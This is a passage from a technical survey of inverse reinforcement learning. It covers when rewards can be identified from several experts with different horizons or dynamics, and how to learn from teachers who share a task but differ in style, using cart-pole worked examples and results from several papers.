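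The cross-scoring in *Habitats* would suit the balancer and the target-seeker. Suppose the cart starts at rest at 0 with the pole upright, and the target is x* = 1. The balancer's policy does nothing, so its cost is zero under the balancer's cost function but 1 per unit of time, forever, under the target-seeker's. The target-seeker's policy reaches the target with a total cost of 3.46 under its own cost function. A learner that pooled the two experts and stopped at 0.5 would keep incurring a cost of 0.25 per unit of time under the target-seeker's function, even if it balanced the pole perfectly.

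## Two experts with the same goal but different horizons or surroundings

Pooling runs from the balancer and the target-seeker misleads the learner because their goals differ. Two experts with the same goal, however, can reveal more about the reward than either does alone. If they plan over different horizons, or if their carts respond differently to a push, the same reward leads them to behave differently, and comparing them can rule out rewards that fit only one of them. Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can then recover the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two situations differ enough. Rolland and colleagues gave a condition that a computer can check to determine whether they do.

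### Equating two expressions for one reward

A soft-optimal expert's policy determines the reward except for one free number per state, the value v(s). Suppose that experts 1 and 2 have the same reward and the same λ, but different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, or different transitions. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

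E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under each expert's own transitions. If the learner knows the policies, the transitions, λ and the discount factors, only the values are unknown. Collecting them on the left gives

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

This is a system of linear equations. With n states and k actions, it has nk equations and 2n unknowns, so two actions are enough to give as many equations as unknowns. But adding a constant to the reward changes both experts' values and neither policy, so the equations can't all be independent, and at least one degree of freedom always remains.

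The rank of the system, meaning the number of independent equations, is therefore at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues, who write this bound as 2|S| − 1, prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches it. If it does, only the added constant remains undetermined, and substituting v₁ into the first expert's formula gives the reward. If the rank is lower, the values can also change in some other way that satisfies every equation but alters the reward by more than a constant.

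Cao and colleagues stated their condition differently, calling two environments "value-distinguishing" if the left-hand side can be zero for every state and action only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. Rolland and colleagues show that the two conditions are equivalent, because the functions that make the left-hand side zero are exactly those by which solutions can differ. The rank version is easier to use because it replaces a statement about all possible functions with one standard computation. It also extends to three experts, where the required rank is 3n − 1.

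### A short-sighted and a far-sighted expert

In the two-state cart example from the first section, the push reward (1.10 for pushing right) and the place reward (2.20 for being on the right) fitted one expert with γ = 0.5 equally well. "Stay" here means the push that leaves the cart where it is, and "switch" means the other push.

We now add a short-sighted expert with γ = 0, who considers only the immediate reward and chooses "stay" and "switch" equally often. We write v₁ for the short-sighted expert's values and v₂ for the far-sighted expert's. The four equations are as follows.

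| Cart is on the | Action | Short-sighted expert | Far-sighted expert | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay | 0.50 | 0.25 | v₁(L) − 0.5v₂(L) = −0.69 |
| left | switch | 0.50 | 0.75 | v₁(L) − v₂(L) + 0.5v₂(R) = 0.41 |
| right | stay | 0.50 | 0.75 | v₁(R) − 0.5v₂(R) = 0.41 |
| right | switch | 0.50 | 0.25 | v₁(R) − v₂(R) + 0.5v₂(L) = −0.69 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5(v₂(L) − v₂(R)) = −1.10, so the far-sighted expert values the right side 2.20 more than the left. The last two equations give the same answer. The rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. For either action, the reward formula now gives a reward 2.20 higher on the right than on the left, which is the place reward. If the short-sighted expert had also pushed right three quarters of the time, the same calculation would have given the push reward.

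The short-sighted expert's choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not whether it is better for the cart to be on the left or the right. The far-sighted expert's choices depend on both the immediate reward and the value of the place where the cart ends up. Subtracting the short-sighted expert's preferences from the far-sighted expert's isolates the part due to that value, which lets the learner compare states.

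When experts share the same transitions and differ only in their discount factors, the rank condition simplifies to requiring that any function of the state be constant if its average at the next step is the same for every action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for a different problem, using a single expert to identify a reward that depends only on the state. A second expert with a different discount factor therefore helps in exactly those environments where one expert would be enough if the reward were known to depend only on the state.

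Different surroundings can also reveal which reward is correct. Suppose that both experts have γ = 0.5, but the second expert's controls are crossed, as in the first section. The push reward and the place reward then predict different pushes, and the rank is again 3. The crossed controls that made the choice of reward matter also let the learner tell the two rewards apart by watching someone use them.

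Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one expert with a fixed deadline can be enough to reveal a reward that stays the same over time. On the last step, the expert has no future to consider and acts like a short-sighted expert, while earlier steps show how it acts with longer horizons. The deadline no longer helps if the reward may change from step to step. The formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then has a free number for every state at every step, and the paper uses prior assumptions about sparsity and rank to narrow the possible rewards.

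Two experts are not always enough to determine the cost. For cart-pole near upright, the general quadratic cost in the previous section had ten unknown ratios, and each expert's controller supplied four gains. Two experts with different pole lengths supply at most eight numbers, so the learner needs at least three lengths unless it can rule out some cost terms in advance.

### Weather and other things outside the experts' control

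Suppose the cart is outdoors and the expert receives a bonus on windy days, whatever the cart does. Pushing the cart can't change the wind, so the bonus doesn't affect the expert's decisions. It also wouldn't affect the decisions of an expert with a different horizon, cart or climate.

Rolland and colleagues prove this in general. They call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its own previous value. If the state contains such a variable, the learner cannot identify the reward from any number of experts, even up to a constant, because it can add one constant to the reward for windy states and another for calm ones. Exogenous variables are common in economics and often include customer demand and stock prices.

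The experts can still reveal whether they prefer a different push when the wind blows, but not whether they like the wind itself. This ambiguity matters only if the learner will later be able to influence the wind, for instance by putting up a screen.

### Rewards that transfer without being identified

If the learner only needs a good policy in a particular new environment, it can tolerate any ambiguity in the reward that makes no difference there. Rolland and colleagues derive an exact condition for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless in this sense. Adding a third expert in the new environment adds n unknown values to the system. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations determine those values and don't constrain the reward any further. Every reward that fits the first two experts then produces an optimal policy in the new environment. If the rank rises by more, at least one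 reward that fits both experts produces a suboptimal policy there.

Two experts are enough for a new environment when watching a third expert there would teach the learner nothing more about the reward. When experts share one environment and differ only in horizon, two are enough for every other horizon if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same result. Without such an action, two experts may not be enough, as in Rolland and colleagues' example with three states and two actions, where the two sides of their condition are 4 and 5.

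The conditions were tested in four environments. For two experts, the required rank is 2n − 1, except in the last row, where the learner also knows which features make up the reward.

| Environment | States | Difference between experts | Rank found / needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 5 actions | 18 | Transitions | 35 / 35 for all 100 random seeds | Identified up to a constant |
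| Grid, 4 moves | 100 | Noise of 0.4 or 0.2, or discount factor | 199 / 199 | Identified up to a constant |
| Grid with wind | 400 | How often the wind blows each way | Always too low | Transfers to new winds after four experts |
| Investing firm | 400 | Size of productivity shocks, 0.02 or 0.04 | 552 / 799 | Transfers to shocks of 0.6 |
| Investing firm, known features | 400 | Same | 803 / 803 | Identified exactly |

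In the windy grid, the agent moves one extra step in the direction of the wind. Each added expert reduced the ambiguity in the reward up to the fourth, after which more experts made no difference. A policy trained on the recovered reward was also optimal for the true reward under a new wind pattern, so the remaining ambiguity was harmless. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the exogenous variable can take.

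The investing firm comes from a standard model in corporate finance. The firm chooses how much to invest, while its productivity changes randomly and independently of that choice. The true reward is sales plus remaining capital minus investment. If the learner knows these three features but not their weights, the unknowns are the 800 values and the three weights, and a rank of 803 determines them all. This also fixes the constant, because no weighted sum of the three features is the same everywhere. The features solve the problem of the exogenous variable by excluding a bonus for high productivity as such, but this means the learner assumes, before seeing any data, that the firm's owner doesn't care about productivity for its own sake.

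These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't test learning from recordings, because the algorithm takes the experts' exact policies as input. With real data, the learner has to estimate the logarithms of action probabilities, which is difficult for actions that experts rarely take. Small errors in estimated transitions can also make a system of low rank look like one of full rank. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest singular value of the system's matrix (a measure of how far it is from losing rank) to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor when the estimated transitions are within ε of the true ones.

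One expert is enough to answer some questions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the logarithm of one expert's policy, treated as a reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the expert's own environment. In the two-state cart, the value of always pushing right is 2.20 higher than that of always pushing left under both the push reward and the place reward, because the potential shaping terms cancel when one value is subtracted from the other.

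### Choosing where to watch the expert

A second environment is often hard to find. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call being able to observe people in different environments a luxury. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of a lower tax had to infer car buyers' preferences from choices made under the high one, so they relied on assumptions about the form of those preferences.

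Robotics laboratories can vary the environment more freely, since changing the mass or friction of an object is usually cheaper than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that chooses the environments itself. If the learner can choose any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the required precision. If its choice is restricted, the paper proposes a greedy rule that picks the environment expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. In a simple maze, this rule clearly outperformed learning from a single environment.

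*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees for learning from a limited number of demonstrations. The learner has a fixed list of environments, such as carts with poles of different lengths. It first watches the expert in each one, because a poor estimate of the reward is not enough to identify the most informative environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

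After n rounds, the loss from planning with the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, even in the worst environment on the list, at a rate that does not depend on the list's length. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is. A wrong assumption about randomness adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. For environments outside the list, an error can remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because the available environments may all fail to reveal the relevant part of the reward.

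### When the horizons are unknown

All of these calculations require the discount factors, which people do not state. Rawat and Rust write that economists often assume the discount factor is known. Van der Laan and colleagues explicitly make this assumption because inferring the discount factor requires further assumptions.

In the two-state cart, the learner can assume a wrong discount factor without noticing. Suppose it correctly takes the short-sighted expert's discount factor to be 0 but believes that the far-sighted expert's is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The equations still have a solution, and the resulting reward reproduces both policies perfectly. But it assigns 1.22 to being on the right, whereas the true reward assigns 2.20. If keeping the cart on the right later carried a penalty of 2 per step, the learner would wrongly conclude that it wasn't worth the penalty.

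Yao, Pan and colleagues studied this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024). In one of their examples, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they care more about immediate changes. They prove that, for any assumed set of distinct discount factors, one can tell from the equations whether a fitting reward exists and whether it is unique. A unique fit can still be the wrong reward, as in the cart example.

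More experts make a wrong assumption easier to detect, because each one adds nk equations but only n unknown values. Yao and colleagues tried discount factors in steps of 0.01 on three small problems with three experts each, and found a fitting reward only at the true values. But when they removed one expert from the smallest problem, every pair of distinct discount factors had a fitting reward. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly, losing more than half of the achievable value in new environments. That problem has four states, but the choice of action matters in only one of them, so many of its equations are duplicates.

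Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that both the rewards and the discount factors can be identified from experts with different planning horizons. That claim is too strong, given the two-expert result. The three-expert result is encouraging, but it comes from three designed problems in which the experts' policies were known exactly.

Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that search for the discount factors and the reward together. In both, an outer search selects a set of discount factors and an inner step finds the best reward for that set. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which selects each new set based on earlier results. On the smallest problem it needed at most 100 trials, while a full grid search would have needed about a million.

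The first algorithm, MPLP-IRL, is for experts who always take the best action. It extends Ng and Russell's maximum-margin linear program by maximising the smallest margin, counting only the states and actions where a strict preference is possible. Adding up the margins of several experts fails. On the smallest problem, it gave the three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, which made two of them indistinguishable. MPLP-IRL's method reduced the average loss in new environments from 21% to 1%.

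The second algorithm, MPMCE-IRL, extends the maximum-entropy method and is for soft-optimal experts. When the discount factors are known, researchers usually solve the maximum-entropy problem by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Yao and colleagues prove that this can fail when the discount factors are also unknown, because the most likely combination of reward and discount factors may not reproduce the experts' policies. So their algorithm measures how far each candidate combination is from matching the experts' feature expectations and rejects those that are too far off.

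Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience, but their estimates of the discount factors were often wrong. On the smallest problem, MPMCE-IRL estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the learned reward lost 21% on average in new environments. The loss was 4% on one of the other two problems and almost zero on the other. Only the true discount factors satisfied the equations for three experts exactly, but the algorithm accepts approximate matches, so it can return other values.

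### Testing whether the goals match

The derivation assumes that both experts have the same reward. If they don't, the equations may have no solution, so the learner can test the assumption by checking whether one exists. When the rank is 2n − 1, the nk equations provide (k − 2)n + 1 consistency checks. With two actions there is only one check, but Rolland and colleagues' random environments, with 18 states and five actions, provide 55. Two experts with unrelated goals would be very unlikely to pass them all.

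In the two-state cart, a shared reward can explain both experts if and only if their log-odds of "stay" over "switch", summed over the two states, are equal. Suppose the short-sighted expert chooses "stay" three quarters of the time on both sides, while the far-sighted expert behaves as before. The equations for the left state now imply that the far-sighted expert values the right side 4.39 more than the left, but those for the right state imply that it values the two sides equally, so no shared reward can explain both experts.

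Passing this check proves much less. Suppose the short-sighted expert is a balancer with no preference about the cart's position, and the far-sighted expert simply likes pushing right. Their policies would match those in the table above exactly. The learner would conclude that both want the cart on the right, though neither does.

More actions make such coincidences rarer. With real data, however, the estimated probabilities never satisfy the equations exactly, so the learner has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce. Rolland and colleagues' algorithm solves the equations by least squares, which returns a compromise reward even when no shared reward exists, so a user who ignores the size of the mismatch could mistake the compromise for a shared reward.

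A large mismatch could mean that the experts have different goals, that the learner has the wrong discount factors or transitions, or that one expert is more erratic than the other. The experts may also agree about the task and differ only in personal preferences. In that case, looking for a single shared reward is too strict, and treating their goals as unrelated ignores what they have in common.

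## Teachers who share a task but differ in style or priorities

Three people who teach the same cart-pole task may all want the pole upright and the cart at its target, but disagree about how much each goal matters. If each run is labeled with its teacher, the learner can either average across the teachers and treat their differences as noise, or split each teacher's reward into a shared part and a personal part.

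### When averaging is safe

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that every teacher's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features. Teacher i has weights w_i = w* + e_i, where all teachers share w* and e_i is noise drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The learner sees one run from each teacher and tries to find a policy that does well under w*. The paper compares this setup to John Rawls's idea that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, and suggests that an AI system could learn a society's values in this way.

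The benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one teacher at random before each run and copies that teacher throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of the teachers'. As in the first section, a policy that matches this average earns the same total reward as the mixture whatever the weights are, so Abbeel and Ng's method and the maximum-entropy method can both match the mixture's reward without knowing w*.

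With real recordings the match is approximate. Suppose that there are d features, each between −1 and 1, and that w* has length at most 1. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a policy that closely matches the recorded features comes within ε of the mixture, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the runs are long enough and the number of teachers is at least

72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

For two features, γ = 0.9, a 95% guarantee and an error of 1 on totals of up to about 14, the formula gives about 53,000 teachers, each recorded for 36 steps. Fewer may well be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

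Equalling the mixture is useful only if the mixture is good. Let μ_i be the feature expectations of teacher i's policy, and μ* those of the best policy for w*. Teacher i does at least as well with their own policy, so w_i·μ_i ≥ w_i·μ*. Substituting w* + e_i for w_i and rearranging gives

w*·μ* − w*·μ_i ≤ e_i·(μ_i − μ*)

The left side is what teacher i's policy loses under the common reward. The right side is small whenever the noise is small, even if the teacher's policy looks quite different from the best one. Each entry of μ_i − μ* is at most 2/(1 − γ), so the average loss is at most 2d√u/(1 − γ), where u is the average squared noise per weight. Noothigattu and colleagues' bound has the same leading term, d√u, plus terms that grow when large errors are more common. They also give an example in which the loss grows in proportion to d.

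Adding teachers doesn't close this gap, because a larger sample still includes the same proportion of teachers whose policies are suboptimal for w*.

### Three teachers, three ways of driving

Suppose there are only three ways to drive the cart, and two features describe a whole run: how steady the pole is and how close the cart stays to the target. The common weights are (1, 1). Teacher 1 has these weights, Teacher 2 has (1.6, 0.4), and Teacher 3 has (0.4, 1.6).

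| Way of driving | Steadiness | Closeness | Common reward (also Teacher 1's) | Teacher 2's reward | Teacher 3's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pole first | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Cart first | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

Each teacher drives differently. Their features average 1/3 and 1/3, so a learner that matches those averages earns 0.67 under the common reward, while driving evenly would earn 1. A learner that could see the teachers' weights would find the best policy by averaging them, because the average is exactly (1, 1), the weights of the common reward.

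If Teachers 2 and 3 had milder preferences, (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3), all three would drive evenly and the average would be perfect.

For any continuous noise distribution, Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem in which no algorithm beats the mixture for every w*, even if the algorithm knows exactly how often teachers choose each policy. They start from three options like those in the table and tune the features until a third of the teachers choose each option, though one option is best. They then add two more features so that a second set of common weights also produces equal thirds but makes a different option best. An algorithm therefore cannot tell from the teachers' choices which set of weights is the true one.

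A learner can sometimes recover the best option without the extra features. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this on problems with a single state, two features and three options. The table above is a scaled version of these problems. Their algorithm assumes Gaussian noise. It calculates the share of teachers who would choose each option under any candidate weights, and adjusts the weights until these shares fit the observed ones. They used 500 simulated teachers, averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions, and compared the algorithm with taking the most popular option.

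With a noise level of 1, the most popular option was usually the wrong one until a feature setting called δ reached about 1. The algorithm found the best option every time at much lower values of δ, where few teachers chose it. With δ fixed at 1, picking the most popular option failed once the noise level reached about 1, while the algorithm still succeeded almost every time at levels well above that. The algorithm failed only near the extremes. A learner can therefore sometimes outdo nearly all its teachers, but these tests gave it the correct noise distribution and didn't involve sequences of decisions.

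### When the differences are large

If Teachers 2 and 3 disagree strongly, with weights of (3, −1) and (−1, 3), Teacher 2 wants the cart away from the target. The average is still (1, 1) and each teacher still drives as in the table, so the recordings are identical. The learner that matches the average behaves as before and still earns 0.67 under the common reward. But Teacher 2 gets only 0.67 from this policy, compared with 3.5 from driving pole first, and the common reward no longer describes anything the teachers agree on. Pooling the balancer and the target-seeker went wrong in a similar way, by producing a preference neither teacher had, for a point halfway between them.

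Shared errors are just as damaging. If all the teachers have Teacher 2's original weights, they all drive pole first, and the learner earns 0.5 instead of 1 however many teachers it watches. Noothigattu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in moral decisions, where a group's values may not centre on a reasonable moral system.

*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) shows how pooling demonstrations can harm individual teachers. In a nine-by-nine grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver, expert A likes silver and is neutral about gold, expert B likes gold and is neutral about silver, and a third expert likes both. A learner that pooled all their demonstrations did well for the third expert, who benefits from collecting either metal. For A and B, its total reward was not positive even in the best of five attempts.

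### A shared reward network and a personal one

To serve each teacher, the learner has to keep the differences. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give each strategy i the reward

R_i(s,a) = R₀(s,a) + α_i P_i(s,a)

R₀ is the task reward shared by all strategies, P_i is the part of the reward specific to strategy i, and α_i is a weight chosen in advance. One neural network represents R₀, and a separate one represents each P_i. The method assumes that every demonstrator performs the task nearly optimally and prioritizes it over personal style.

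Training builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL uses a classifier like GAIL's, but constructs it from a reward function f and the learner's policy π:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Improving the classifier therefore improves the reward. Chen and colleagues set f equal to R_i and go through the strategies in turn. For each one, the learner runs its current policy for that strategy and draws an equal number of recorded expert runs. It trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart, which updates both the shared network and the personal one. A penalty of α_i times the average size of P_i pulls the personal reward towards zero during this training. The learner then scores its own runs with R_i and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. The shared network receives updates from every strategy, and each personal network from only one.

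"Distillation" usually means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Chen and colleagues first considered learning a complete reward for each strategy and distilling the common part into R₀. But a half-trained R₀ would hinder the other networks' training. Adding the common and strategy-specific parts inside the classifier lets R₀ learn directly from the demonstrations.

### Why the split needs a penalty

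Without the penalty, the learner could not determine the split between R₀ and the P_i, even if it had every R_i exactly. It could add any function h(s,a) to R₀ and subtract h/α_i from each P_i without changing any R_i. For example, it could set R₀ to zero and put the whole task into the personal parts.

The penalty determines which of these splits is selected. Suppose three teachers assign the following total rewards to three pole positions and visit each position equally often. All three want the pole upright, but the second also slightly likes a left lean, and the third a right lean.

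| Pole | First teacher | Second teacher | Third teacher | Middle value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| Upright | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leans right | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.67 |

Since α_i P_i = R_i − R₀, penalising the absolute size of the personal parts makes R₀ the median of each row. Penalising their squares would make R₀ the mean if the α_i are equal. Splitting is therefore also a kind of averaging, but it averages rewards instead of behaviour and keeps each teacher's difference from R₀.

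It can also count a personal preference as part of the task. If two of the three teachers liked a left lean, the middle value in the first row would be 8, and the shared reward would include their preference. The same happens in places that only one teacher visits. The penalty counts a teacher's personal reward only where that teacher's strategy goes, so the learner can avoid the penalty there by putting everything into R₀. The R_i are also uncertain. As in the first section, demonstrations leave one free number per state for each teacher, and the penalty may favor values that make the teachers look more alike than they are.

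### Pendulums and table tennis

One of Chen and colleagues' tests uses a pendulum on a cart, essentially the cart-pole task. They removed the rule that ends a run when the pole falls and let every run last up to 1,000 steps, so a learner could not succeed just by inferring a reward for keeping the run going. The true task reward was minus the size of the pole's angle. Twenty simulated experts balanced the pole in different styles. Most held it at a particular angle, and some moved the cart back and forth.

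The learned R₀ correlated at 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for ordinary AIRL. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.943 for R₀ and 0.89 for AIRL. For the pendulum, with the cart and the pole's angular velocity held at zero, R₀ peaked near upright, while one personal reward favoured a left lean and another a right lean.

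The personal rewards were less accurate. On the pendulum, their average correlation with the true style preferences was 0.779, compared with 0.635 for AIRL trained separately on each style. This advantage is uncertain, because the p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about 0.086. The pendulum experts also suited the method unusually well, because Chen and colleagues had trained them on a task reward plus a weighted bonus for being different, the same sum the learner assumes.

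In the table-tennis experiment, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls with a push, slice or topspin stroke, from forehand and backhand positions. The researchers kept only successful returns whose movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each strategy, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and it returned 90% with topspin, its best stroke. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 on successful demonstrations and 1.284 on copies altered to look like failed returns. These results are good evidence that the method works on a physical robot, but weaker evidence that it captures personal style, because the labels referred to strokes the researchers had assigned.

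### REPRESENT and weaker demonstrations

*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) drops the assumption that every demonstrator is nearly optimal. Its method, REPRESENT, first fits a rough reward and policy to each strategy. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to each policy and fits a smooth curve to show how the estimated reward falls. Finally, it trains a shared network and personal networks so that their summed reward over a run follows the curve. The training objective again penalises large personal rewards, and an extra term encourages each strategy's reward to be lower on other strategies' runs than on its own.

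The main tests used two simulated strategies per robot, with training stopped early so that the demonstrations would be poor. In the table, "correlation" compares the learned shared reward with the true task reward, and the other columns give true task scores. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

| Robot | Correlation, REPRESENT | Correlation, 2020 method | Demonstrations | Policy from shared reward | Policies from shared plus personal reward |
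|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.949 | 0.551 | 1,393 | 1,692 | 1,316 and 2,893 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.929 | 0.709 | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,930 and 3,861 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 0.999 | −0.303 | 1,040 | 9,351 | 9,351 and 9,350 |

REPRESENT clearly performs better with poor demonstrations. The 2020 method's result for the double pendulum varied so much between random seeds (standard deviation 0.75) that its negative average means little.

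The last two columns give reason to doubt that the shared and personal rewards fully separate task from style. On the hopper, the policy trained with the second strategy's personal reward scored 2,893 on the true task, far more than the policy trained on the shared reward alone. On the half-cheetah, adding either strategy's personal reward also improved the score. If R₀ contained the whole task and the personal rewards contained only style, adding them should not usually help. The personal networks probably learned some of the task, though the personal rewards may instead have made learning easier.

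In the hopper task, removing the penalty raised the shared-reward policy's score from 1,692 to 1,785 and lowered the two strategy scores to 1,090 and 2,269. A useful split can therefore emerge without the penalty, probably because the shared network learns from all the data and picks up common patterns first, but the demonstrations alone don't guarantee one.

Xue and colleagues also collected human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen, where a keyboard-controlled robot arm moved a kettle by pushing its body or holding its handle. The policy trained on the shared reward scored −106, better than the two sets of demonstrations (−123 and −174) and behaviour cloning (−468 and −529). They have not yet tried REPRESENT on a physical robot, and it requires each demonstration to be labelled with the strategy used.

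### Using assigned tasks to expose a fixed preference

Separating the task reward from a teacher's own preferences would be much easier if the learner knew one of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who performs many tasks with the same intrinsic preferences. In each task, the person maximises θ* + R, where R is the known reward for the assigned task and θ* represents the person's unknown preferences. For a driver, R might reward parking in a particular space, while θ* includes courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

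As the first section explains, one task cannot reveal θ*, but a learner that chooses the tasks can find it by binary search. Suppose the person can either leave the cart at position s or send it to a reference position, where it stays and earns nothing. The person leaves the cart at s only if θ*(s) + R(s) is at least zero. If θ*(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1, the search begins like this.

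| Assigned reward R(s) | Person's choice | Range left for θ*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the cart | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Send it away | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Leave the cart | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | Send it away | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each demonstration halves the range, so seven are enough to find θ*(s) to within 0.01. If a demonstration shows what the person does from every position, it can test all the positions at once, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of positions.

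If the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes it makes instead. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate values for θ* and plans with the one at the centre. When its policy falls short by more than ε, which counts as a mistake, the person demonstrates a better one. The demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. If θ* consists of d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is 48 for d = 2 and ε = 0.1. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number proportional to d log(1/ε).

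A learner can make few mistakes without knowing θ*. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about the person's preferences. The method also assumes that the person gives the assigned reward R its full stated weight. Someone who gave R only half that weight would send the cart away once R(s) fell below −0.6, and the learner would conclude that θ*(s) is 0.6 when it is actually 0.3. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most applications to know the task reward and its relative weight, so they infer the shared part of the reward as well.

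### Borrowing from teachers with related rewards

Sometimes the learner mainly wants one teacher's reward but has only a few of that teacher's runs. Gleave and Habryka fit a separate set of weights θ_i for each teacher and pull them all towards their mean, θ̄. In the notation of the first section, each update becomes

θ_i ← θ_i + η[(μ_i − μ_θi) − κ(θ_i − θ̄)]

where μ_i now stands for teacher i's observed feature expectations, μ_θi for those of the learner's policy under θ_i, and κ for the strength of the pull. With κ = 0, the learner treats each teacher separately. As κ grows, the weights merge and the method approaches averaging. The penalty corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise around a common reward, much as Noothigattu and colleagues do, but it helps the learner estimate each teacher's reward instead of only a policy for the common one.

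In the grid with gold and silver, the learner received 1,000 runs from each of two experts and between 1 and 100 from the third. In all five attempts, it found a near-optimal policy for the third expert after two of that expert's runs. Learning from that expert alone took at least 50 runs in every attempt. Of the three values of κ tested (0.01, 0.1 and 1), 0.1 worked best. When the learner had no runs from A or from B, it failed for that expert, so the other experts' runs could not replace that expert's own.

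Gleave and Habryka had less success when they extended the idea to AIRL. In a simulated valley with a goal flag on one hill and a decoy on the other, AIRL could not reliably learn from an expert whose goal switched hills between runs, even with 100 demonstrations. Reward network distillation builds on AIRL, so it may have similar trouble with a teacher who uses several very different routes.

A more recent method, from Tran, Wan and colleagues' (2026) *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lets teachers differ in more than their distance from a mean. It models each teacher's log-odds of choosing each action over a reference action as that teacher's own mixture of a few shared patterns. If one teacher's log-odds are halfway between those of two others in every state that all three visited, the learner can predict that teacher's choices in states that only the other two visited.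 To turn policies into rewards, the method assumes that an average of each teacher's rewards over the actions, taken with known weights, has a known value in every state. This supplies the missing number per state, as an anchor action does.

Tran and colleagues simulated 128 teachers, each making 500 decisions, and measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that a teacher had not visited but others had. The correlations were 0.88 for highway driving, 0.53 for a four-room maze and 0.78 for a recommender system. Fitting each teacher separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Fitting one reward to all the teachers still performed poorly because, although it covered more states, it ignored differences in what the teachers wanted.

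The variety of teachers who visit a state matters more than their number. If they all have the same mixture of patterns, their choices can't show how someone with a different mixture would act there. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted data from the teachers who revealed most about one pattern. Errors in that pattern grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those teachers. All of these tests used synthetic teachers. For robots, *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines a few demonstrations of a new task with many demonstrations of related tasks and practice on the new task. Liu and Zhang report an average success rate of 81.2%, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task.

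### The same objectives with different weights

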